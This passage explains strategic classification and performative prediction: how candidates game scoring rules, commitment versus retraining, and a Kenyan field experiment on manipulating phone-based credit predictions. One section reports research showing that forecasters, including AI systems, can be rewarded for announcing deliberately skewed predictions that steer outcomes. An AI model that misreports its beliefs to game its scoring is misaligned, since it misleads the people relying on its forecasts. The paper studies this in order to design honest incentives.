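The weight w is how much the decision rises with each extra point of score, and w₀ is a constant. The candidate wants a high y but pays (x − q)²/(2·m·g) to show x instead of q. The manipulability m is the same for everyone and is higher for features that are easier to fake. Another point of inflation raises the decision by w and costs (x − q)/(m·g). The candidate inflates until these are equal, so the shown score is

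x = q + m·w·g.

A high score may therefore mean high quality or skill at gaming, and the more weight the assessor gives the score, the more it reflects gaming. Substituting x into the rule gives the assessor's error:

y − q = m·w²·g − (1 − w)·q + w₀.

The assessor's loss is the average of the squared error. Suppose that q and g both have a mean of zero and a variance of one, that they are uncorrelated, and that m = 1. The best w₀ is then zero, and the product of q and g averages out to zero, which leaves

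loss = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the cost of responding too little to quality, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. (Average gaming ability would normally be above zero, but this only adds the same amount to every decision, and the assessor can subtract it through w₀. Only the differences between candidates do damage.)

An assessor that gathers its data before anyone has a reason to game finds that x equals q and naively sets w = 1. Once candidates respond, its loss is 1.00, no better than ignoring the scores and giving everyone the average decision. It can then re-estimate the weight from the new data, which gives 1/(1 + w²) if candidates have responded to a weight of w. Starting from 1, repeated re-estimation gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. Data gathered under a weight of 0.68 lead to the same weight again, so this is a fixed point, called a performatively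 stable rule in performative prediction. The loss there is 0.32. An assessor that instead minimises the loss formula directly, and commits to the result, chooses 0.59 and has a loss of 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik split the loss into the error that would remain even with the best linear estimate from the shown scores, and the error added by using a weight different from the one in that estimate.

| Rule | Weight w | Loss from uninformative scores | Loss from using the wrong weight | Total loss |
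|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from taking gaming into account at all. Commitment reduces the remaining loss by only about a tenth. When manipulability rises to m = 2, the naive rule has a loss of 4, four times the loss from ignoring the score. The fixed point then has a loss of 0.50, and the best committed rule has a loss of 0.46.

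### Why it helps to underuse the data

At the fixed point, the assessor uses the best linear weight for the scores it receives. The only problem is that gaming has made those scores less informative. If the assessor reduces the weight slightly, candidates game less and the scores become more informative. This gain outweighs the harm from using a slightly wrong weight, which is tiny because the assessor starts from the best one.

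Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces the loss from uninformative scores by about 0.0064 and adds about 0.0004 in loss from using the wrong weight. Lowering it to 0.66 instead roughly doubles the gain, to 0.0128, and quadruples the harm, to 0.0015. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss. Below 0.59, further reductions add more loss than they remove. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always above zero and below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between quality and gaming ability.

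The commitment is hard to keep for the same reason. Once candidates have responded to the weight of 0.59, the assessor can see from the data that 0.74 would be the best weight for those scores. Switching then would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But candidates who expect the switch will inflate their scores more from the start, and the assessor will lose the benefit of committing to the lower weight.

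Competition can also rule out commitment. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage against other banks, as does one college among many that underuses test scores. They expect the fixed point to prevail in such markets, making decisions less accurate overall. A dominant search engine can commit more easily because website owners adapt to its rule in particular.

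### When gaming ability is related to quality

Costly effort to impress an assessor can also reveal the truth. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling, education costs able workers less than others. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 1 and costs an able worker 0.6 and a less able one 1.2. Only able workers get the degree, so employers can identify them perfectly even if the education teaches nothing, though each able worker bears the 0.6 cost. Frankel and Kartik point out that commitment doesn't make an assessor more accurate in such a setting, because the fixed point already reveals everything.

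Their own model works like Spence's if everyone has the same gaming ability. A better candidate starts closer to any given score and so needs less effort to reach it, which keeps the candidates in the right order. This no longer holds when gaming ability varies and is hidden, because a weaker candidate who is good at gaming may reach a high score with less effort than a better one.

Less information is lost when quality and gaming ability are positively correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect this in school testing, where richer families can give their children both better preparation and more coaching. They consider a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

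Commitment can matter far more when the correlation is negative. In one extreme case, gaming ability is almost the exact opposite of quality and m is just above 0.25, with both variances still at one. With a weight of 2, worse candidates inflate their scores enough to halve the differences between candidates, but the weight doubles those differences back, so the decisions are almost perfect. The only fixed point, however, is near 4. At that weight, worse candidates inflate so much more that everybody has almost the same score, and the assessor does hardly better than with no data.

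The advice to underuse data reverses if the assessor values gaming ability enough for its own sake. A college may care about how well applicants can study for a test, because that skill will also help them in their courses. A heavier weight makes scores vary more with g, and so makes them more informative about that skill. Suppose the assessor wants to estimate (1 − k)·q + k·g, where k is the importance of gaming ability, and q and g are uncorrelated. For m = 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a turning point of k ≈ 0.38, above which the best committed weight is higher than the fixed point. For m = 2, the turning point rises to 0.5. The result can also reverse if the assessor benefits directly from high scores, as a firm does when the score is the output of a trial project. An assessor that cares about the resources candidates use on gaming has a reason to lower the weight further.

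### Ceilings and nonlinear rules

If scores have a maximum, the assessor may be unable to recover the truth even when all candidates are equally able to game. Frankel and Kartik show this with a score that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose half the candidates are good and always show 1. The other half are bad and can fake a 1, which lowers their payoff by 0.4. The naive rule sets the decision equal to the score, so every bad candidate fakes a 1 and the loss is 0.5. At the fixed point, the assessor knows that everyone shows 1 and gives them all a decision of 0.5. Bad candidates still fake it, because a score of 0 would bring a decision of 0. The assessor cannot correct for the faking because good and bad candidates look identical, and the loss is 0.25.

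Suppose the assessor commits to giving 0.3 for a score of 0 and 0.7 for a score of 1. The gap between the two decisions is then just small enough that candidates no longer benefit from faking, so the assessor can tell exactly who is good from the scores, and the loss falls to 0.09. The remaining loss comes from the commitment, because the assessor now knows who deserves 0 and who deserves 1 but must give them 0.3 and 0.7.

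The loss of 0.29 in the main model is the lowest only among linear rules. Ball proves that when gaming ability varies enough, some nonlinear rules do better than the best linear one, but considers the rules constructed in the proof unrealistic. Those rules accept only two specific scores, possibly far from anyone's true score, and punish every other score. In an *Online Appendix*, Ball also shows that if the assessor can't commit to a rule and gaming ability varies independently enough across features, no equilibrium, linear or nonlinear, reveals all the information in the true features.

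### Scores that combine several features

Ball mainly studies a partial form of commitment that credit scores make possible. A scoring company sees all of a borrower's features and commits to a formula, and the lender sees only the resulting score. The lender makes no commitment and can use the score as it likes, but it can't reweight the features as it would prefer after the fact.

The lender has to be willing to follow the formula. If the company simply reduced every weight, the lender would notice that the scores understated the differences between borrowers and would scale them back up. The best formula therefore gives some features less weight than the data would justify and others more, so that the score is still right on average. Ball finds that it underweights features in which gaming ability varies widely, or whose true values are especially good indicators of quality. With a single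 feature, a linear score can't help, because the lender can work out the feature from the score.

Consider two features whose true values equal quality plus an independent error, where quality and both errors have a variance of one. Gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Solving Ball's equations gives these weights:

| What the lender sees and can promise | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Loss |
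|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, no commitment | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Only the score, no commitment | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Both features, full commitment | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A lender that could see the features behind the score would want to lower the first weight from 0.350 to 0.335 and raise the second from 0.273 to 0.289. With only the score, it can do no better than accept the formula. Adding random noise to a linear formula would not improve it.

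The gain is very small in this case. Even without gaming, the loss would be 0.333, because the features are imperfect indicators of quality. Gaming adds about 0.044 when the lender sees both features and can't commit. The score removes only about 1% of that added loss, and full commitment removes about 5%. Ball proves that an optimal score is almost always more accurate than full disclosure when there are several features, but not that the difference will be large enough to matter to a lender.

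## Can repeated retraining replace anticipation?

The rules in the last two sections depended on the assessor knowing something about how candidates respond, such as what manipulation costs them or how widely their gaming ability varies. Many organisations don't try to find this out. They deploy a model, collect new data, retrain it and repeat. Retraining worked fairly well in the model of hidden gaming ability, where it settled at a weight of 0.68 and the loss was only a little higher than under the best committed rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general theory of when retraining settles and how good the result is.

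### Stability and optimality

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, which can happen without gaming. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, the high rate makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead reduce the congestion it predicts, because drivers avoid a road they expect to be congested.

Write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as its cutoff or the weights on its features. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

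PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

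1/2 + μX + εθX.

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. μ measures how well the feature predicts the toss, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome towards itself. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, heads comes up 70% of the time when X = 1 if no model influences the toss, so ordinary learning sets θ to 0.20. Deploying that model raises the chance to 72%, and retraining then sets θ to 0.22. Further rounds converge to μ/(1 − ε), or 0.222, whereas the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

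| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points. This makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the inaccuracy.

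### Retraining the cutoff

Strategic classification is a special case of this theory. Here, each example drawn from D(θ) consists of the features a candidate shows in response to the model and the candidate's original label. The performative risk is then the assessor's error after candidates have responded, and the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

In the running example, retraining removes only half of the error. When the assessor publishes a cutoff of 0.5, a quarter of all candidates are unqualified and show exactly that score. Rejecting them minimizes errors, so the assessor retrains and moves the cutoff slightly above 0.5. Candidates aim for the new cutoff, and the assessor moves it again. As the cutoff rises, fewer unqualified candidates can reach it, and more qualified ones have to raise their scores to meet it. At 0.625, half of the candidates who raise their scores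 to the cutoff are qualified, so rejecting them all would no longer reduce the number of errors. The cutoff stops rising there, and the assessor still wrongly accepts the 12.5% of candidates with true scores between 0.375 and 0.5. A cutoff of 0.75 is also stable and produces no errors, but retraining from 0.5 never reaches it.

Even then, the cutoff stops at 0.625 only if the assessor keeps it there when other cutoffs fit the data equally well. Nobody shows a score between 0.375 and 0.625, so an algorithm that placed the cutoff in the middle of this gap would move it back to 0.5, and it would start rising again.

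### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call retraining repeated risk minimisation, because each round finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Their main theorem uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance that cases would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
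- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes. If the loss has the shape of a steep bowl, new data can't shift its lowest point far.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value.

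Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, even a tiny response to the model can prevent convergence. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ times the outcome y, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ. If θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, which moves the best θ to 1. Each retraining then switches the model between −1 and 1, however small ε is. Without smoothness, the slope of the loss can change abruptly, so a small shift in the data may move the best model far.

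In the model of hidden gaming ability, the response can be too strong for retraining to settle. Retraining turns a weight of w into 1/(1 + m²w²), where m is the manipulability of the score. The weight settles if m is below 2, but at m = 3 it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. Under the high weight, scores mostly reflect gaming, so the assessor almost ignores them in the next round. Candidates then have little reason to game, the scores become informative again, and the assessor returns to the high weight. The average loss over the two rounds is 3.0, three times the loss from ignoring the scores altogether. Retraining would leave a weight of 0.40 unchanged, with a loss of 0.60, but it doesn't reach that weight. The best weight to commit to in advance is 0.33, with a loss of 0.56.

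Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam, and drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. A jam then happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes in behavior are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. One solution is to switch between models at random. If the app is equally likely to forecast 50% or just below it, jams happen half the time, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

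### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records from a public credit dataset, covering 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. The bank predicted default by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by shifting each of the three features by ε times its weight.

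Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Only the run with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, which here requires ε to be below 0.03. At ε = 0.01 the response is very weak, since a weight of 1 moves a feature by one hundredth of its standard deviation. The theorem's condition is conservative, however. A slower procedure that takes one gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although none of its runs met the condition for that procedure. The researchers also tracked loss and accuracy each round in a run at ε = 80 to check that the loss was a good guide to accuracy.

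In a smaller version with two features, both open to gaming, retraining settled close to the performative optimum when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that in some cases retraining on the latest data converges no faster than the original theorem guarantees. An assessor can do somewhat better by keeping old data. In a closely related setting, averaging the last two datasets raised the guarantee's limit on the equivalent of εβ/γ by about 15%.

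When responses are much stronger, a stable model may be hard to find even if one exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard. This means an efficient general method for finding stable models would also solve a large family of fixed-point problems that have no known efficient algorithm.

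### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound is often too loose to be useful, and that stability can be a poor substitute for optimality because the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

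Their example is a short formula, which a town's bus service can illustrate. The town runs θ buses an hour at a cost of θ²/2. Each bus brings a benefit of z = 0.75θ, which grows with the service because people come to rely on it. The loss is the cost minus the total benefit, or θ²/2 − θz. A planner who treats z as fixed minimises this loss by running z buses an hour. If the town starts with 4 buses an hour, z is 3, so the planner cuts the service to 3. That lowers z to 2.25, so the planner cuts the service again.

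Retraining converges smoothly to zero buses, the only stable point, but every round leaves the town worse off. Once people have responded, the net benefit of running θ buses is 0.25θ², which falls from 4 with four buses to 2.25 with three, and eventually to zero. A planner who anticipated the response would run as many buses as the town could fit. If that is 10, the bound allows the stable and optimal points to be 15 buses apart, which is more than the whole range of 0 to 10.

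In this example γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. Miller and colleagues show that retraining leads to the worst point here whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. An assessor therefore can't use the convergence theorem to judge whether the stable model is any good.

One proposal is for the assessor to learn the response and then optimise against it. The assessor first deploys a range of models to estimate how the data shift with θ, then searches for the model with the lowest performative risk under the estimated response. This works well when the data shift in proportion to θ, as in the credit simulation, where the performative risk can have a single local minimum even when the response is strong. The method is a form of anticipation, but the assessor estimates the response from data instead of deriving it from a known manipulation cost.

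### Retraining under strong feedback

Retraining can cope with strong feedback if something in the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose a video's average watch time equals its quality plus three times the prediction. Starting from a prediction of zero, successive rounds of retraining predict 1, 4, 13 and then 40 times the quality, and the predictions keep growing without limit.

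Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 7, retraining converges to predictions equal to a quarter of each video's quality. The platform then ranks the videos correctly, even though its influence on watch time is three times as strong as that of quality. But its predictions are far too low, because actual watch time is 1.75 times the quality, or seven times the prediction. Without the penalty, the only stable prediction would be minus half the quality, which would rank the best videos last.

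The platform can also measure its influence in this model by comparing how much the predictions change in two successive rounds. Here each change is 3/7 of the previous one, and multiplying that ratio by 7 gives the feedback of 3. After two rounds of retraining, the platform can therefore use a calculation instead of continuing to retrain blindly.

This result applies when each retrained prediction is a fixed part plus a part that depends linearly on the previous prediction. Hardt proves that it still holds however much the frequency of each kind of case changes, but gaming can also change what a given score means. In the model of hidden gaming ability, the retrained weight, 1/(1 + m²w²), isn't linear in the old weight, so the result doesn't apply to that model.

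### Who adapts faster

All of these models assume that candidates have fully responded before the assessor retrains. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) drops this assumption. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. But if the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. They have to write messages that will get past the filter the provider trains in response. This makes the spammers the leaders in the Stackelberg game and the provider the follower.

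Ride-sharing drivers have used this kind of leadership. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and logged back on once fares had surged.

"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that, under suitable conditions, an assessor that retrains much more slowly than candidates adapt ends up at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, while one that retrains much faster ends up at the equilibrium in which the candidates lead. For logistic regression with fixed labels, both sides prefer the candidates to lead. Signal jamming offers an intuition for this, because a group that expects the assessor to subtract its inflation has less reason to inflate.

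This argument holds only if the candidates act as a group. Zrnic and colleagues represent them by one combined action. But a single borrower's choices barely affect the next version of a bank's model, so the borrower still gains from gaming, whatever the bank does later.

In a model with many competing lenders, faster adaptation can hurt the lenders. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, divide lenders into moderate and strict ones. Moderate lenders accept good borrowers, but also bad borrowers who fake their information. Strict lenders reject the fakers, but also any good borrower who hasn't made a costly extra effort to look reliable. Lenders and borrowers gradually switch to whichever strategy has been giving better results.

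In one version, 85% of borrowers are good, and a lender gains 20 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default. In the end, either all lenders are strict and all good borrowers make the extra effort, or all lenders are moderate and all bad borrowers get loans by faking. Faking succeeded from 30% of starting points when both sides adapted at the same speed, and from 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast.

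The equations suggest why. Once all bad borrowers fake, a moderate lender earns more than a strict one as long as fewer than about 56% of good borrowers make the extra effort that strictness requires. Fast lenders may give up on strictness before enough borrowers have adjusted, and they then earn an average of 9.5 per applicant instead of 17.

Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't entirely fit with Zrnic and colleagues' findings, and suggest that competition between lenders may explain the difference. The two models also differ in how the decision-maker adapts. The assessor in the 2021 model fits a new classifier to candidates' behaviour, while the lenders in the 2025 model only choose between two fixed policies and never learn to recognise a fake. Which model is closer to real lending depends on whether new data help lenders detect fakes.

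### What retraining needs in practice

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the field's first half-decade and explains why so much of it aims at stability. An assessor can check whether a model is stable by retraining on only the data that model produces and seeing whether anything changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the assessor would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would 
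itself produce. Most algorithms that look for the optimum therefore need strong assumptions about the distribution map, or a mathematical description of it.

Retraining also has practical drawbacks. It can take many rounds, each with a large sample, and the theory assumes that people have finished responding before the next round starts. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a model works, and the bank then has to wait again to see who defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when an assessor has to rely on real data and people respond this slowly.

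With small samples, an assessor may mistake random variation for a response to its model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence regions for the retrained models and the stable point, which help distinguish random variation from a real response.

The survey found no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to a range of deployed models. Researchers usually take a fixed dataset and add a simulated response, most often the best response from strategic classification. The experiments therefore show how retraining behaves if people respond as simulated, but they can't show how strongly people respond in an actual credit market.

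### Forecasters who influence the outcome

A model may minimise performative risk by making inaccurate predictions, as the optimal model does in the coin example. This matters most when people rely on the prediction itself. A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if forecasters who can't influence the outcome get the best score on average only by reporting exactly what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error.

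*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters, human or AI, whose reports influence the outcome. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. In the coin example with X = 1, the only honest forecast is 72.2%. But a forecaster paid by the Brier score earns the most by announcing 75%, even though the chance of heads is then 72.5%. When the influence is linear and the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the gap between that report and the resulting chance equals the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In this example, the gap is 0.1 times 25, or 2.5 percentage points.

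Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the only honest forecast doesn't score highest, even though the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules make the error as small as one likes, but they must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might gain millions of dollars from accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a certain level, which rises with the forecaster's influence.

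In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated kinds of influence, the best-paid forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10. (This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.)

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The 2025 paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which the decision-maker chooses the less predictable of two actions whenever the forecast for the more predictable one is close to correct. Under the Brier score, the forecaster then does best by giving wrong forecasts for both.

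When forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict, retraining has an advantage over optimising with full anticipation. If retraining scores each new forecast against the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, influencing outcomes can't improve the new forecast's score. Any stable forecast, meaning one that this procedure leaves unchanged, is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend stability over optimality as a goal for AI systems whose only task is to make predictions.

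More than one forecast can be honest, and each can lead to a different outcome. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so. In one example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. Under the example's formula, retraining from a forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and retraining from one above 60% leads to 90%. Both results are honest forecasts, but the bank is likely to survive only if the newspaper's first forecast was below 60%.

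## Do people respond the way the models assume?

Nearly all the tests so far have simulated candidates by assuming that they know the rule, know how much effort or money each change would take, and choose the best response exactly. A field experiment in Kenya instead paid real people under many different rules and recorded what they did.

### A phone app that paid people for seeming rich

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes the experiment, which ran in Nairobi in 2019 and January 2020. (An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported fewer results.) At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from a digital lender. These lenders score applicants on how they use their phones, and borrowers had begun to work out what raises a score. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then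 took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build a similar app, which 1,557 adults installed. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, the battery level and which apps people used, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income. The researchers knew the true answers from a survey at enrolment.

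Each week, participants agreed to take part before they saw that week's offer. In control weeks, their pay didn't depend on their phone use, so the researchers could observe participants' normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, or like people with some other characteristic.

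### Measuring the manipulation cost

The weeks that rewarded a single behaviour gave the researchers their estimates of the manipulation cost. They assumed that doing d more of something than usual costs a person

c·d²/(2g),

where c depends on the behaviour and g is the person's gaming ability. Someone who earns β for each extra action then does d = g·β/c more of them. The app chose β at random, so the average change in behaviour reveals c. For a person with a gaming ability of 1, the estimates imply these responses:

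| Behaviour | Cost c (in cents) | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People varied widely in their ability to game. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this, since people who called their skills advanced found it only about 9% easier than others. Most of the variation was therefore hidden from the assessor, and Frankel and Kartik showed that gaming destroys information under that condition.

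With this cost function, people who optimise should respond in proportion to the payment. On average, participants roughly did, although they seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Few participants faced penalties, so the evidence for this difference is weak. The average response also doesn't show that each person calculated correctly. Someone who barely responded to a payment for texts may have found texting a nuisance or may have misunderstood the offer, and the estimated cost includes both. An assessor that only wants to predict behaviour can still use this estimate if people make similar mistakes under the next rule.

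Guessing how hard each behavior is to change is much less reliable than measuring it. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The difficulties implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Respondents thought sending texts was about 1.4 times as easy to increase as making calls, but the measured ratio was 14. Rough guesses may still be useful. In a simulation, a disclosed rule for predicting income had an average error of $3.88 if it ignored gaming, $3.64 if it used the guesses and $3.59 if it used the measurements. For predicting intelligence, all three rules did about equally well.

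### The adjusted rule against the standard one

The standard rule in the experiment was a LASSO regression, a common method that drops the features that add least to a prediction. The researchers limited every rule to three features so that people could read it on a small screen. A standard rule with weights β and a constant α minimises the average of

(y − α − Σ βₖxₖ)²,

where y is the right payment for a person and xₖ is the person's normal level of behaviour k. The adjusted rule replaces xₖ with the level it expects once people respond:

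(y − α − Σ βₖ(xₖ + g·βₖ/cₖ))².

The researchers averaged this over many values of g drawn from their estimate of how gaming ability varies. The same method gave a best committed weight of 0.59 in the model of hidden gaming ability, but here they used several features and costs measured from real people.

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, which led to these two rules for income:

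| Behaviour | Standard rule (cents per action) | Adjusted rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change. It cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters and replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

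In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or an adjusted rule. They either disclosed the rule or told people only which characteristic the app would predict. The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across eight characteristics, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

| Condition | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
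|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with nothing to gain from gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If an assessor switched to the adjusted rule and disclosed that instead, error would rise by only 9.3%. When both rules were public, the adjusted one had 11% less error, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the rules were equally good. For income alone the gap was 5%, which could easily be chance. In the 2020 version, which used only three characteristics, the overall gap was 13%.

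Neither rule was good at telling people apart, so these gains come from avoiding damage. In the control data, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. The 11% may also be too high for a typical prediction task. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, and they acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this favours characteristics sensitive to gaming.

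Two other objections matter less. Some participants had helped measure the costs, but the adjusted rule did just as well among people who had never been paid for the behaviours in the rule they faced. Some weeks used preliminary cost estimates and a slightly wrong distribution of gaming ability, but the typical adjusted rule still had 90% of the improvement predicted from the final estimates.

### Less gaming than predicted

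The cost estimates predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed adjusted rules, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules, they predicted $7.78 but the actual error was $4.64, so gaming raised the error much less than the best-response model implied. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that people would game heavily, and that an assessor may not need precise cost estimates to do this.

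Accurate predictions required accounting for differences in people's ability to game the rules. When the researchers removed the hidden part of this variation from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a forecast that nobody would respond at all. It also ranked them poorly when the researchers assumed far too much variation.

In a simulation using the measured costs, the standard rule nearly matched the adjusted rule's performance after about four rounds of retraining, but then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

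### Knowing the rule and misreading it

The hidden rules show what happens when candidates have to guess. Participants who knew only which characteristic the app was looking for often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Those asked to look like high earners made about 5 fewer calls a week on average and sent about 12 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. With the rule disclosed, they made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four figures is precise enough to rule out chance, but the same pattern appeared across all the characteristics. The average change was in the rewarded direction for 38.5% of the behaviours under hidden rules and for 75.4% under disclosed ones. (Whether an assessor should therefore keep its rule secret is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

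People needed some help to understand a disclosed rule. Focus group participants had trouble with decimals, so the app displayed "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message. It also had a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn. At enrolment, the researchers had discussed with participants how they could change each type of behaviour. A loan applicant who sees only a list of factors in a credit score would probably respond less accurately.

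People may also misjudge a rule they have seen. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model candidates who misperceive how much weight a classifier gives each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies supported the idea that people have such biases, and their theory implies that the biases can help or harm the assessor.

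Both can happen. Suppose a rule gives one feature a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, but candidates believe each weight is 0.5. As in the model of hidden gaming ability, they inflate each feature in proportion to the weight they think it has.

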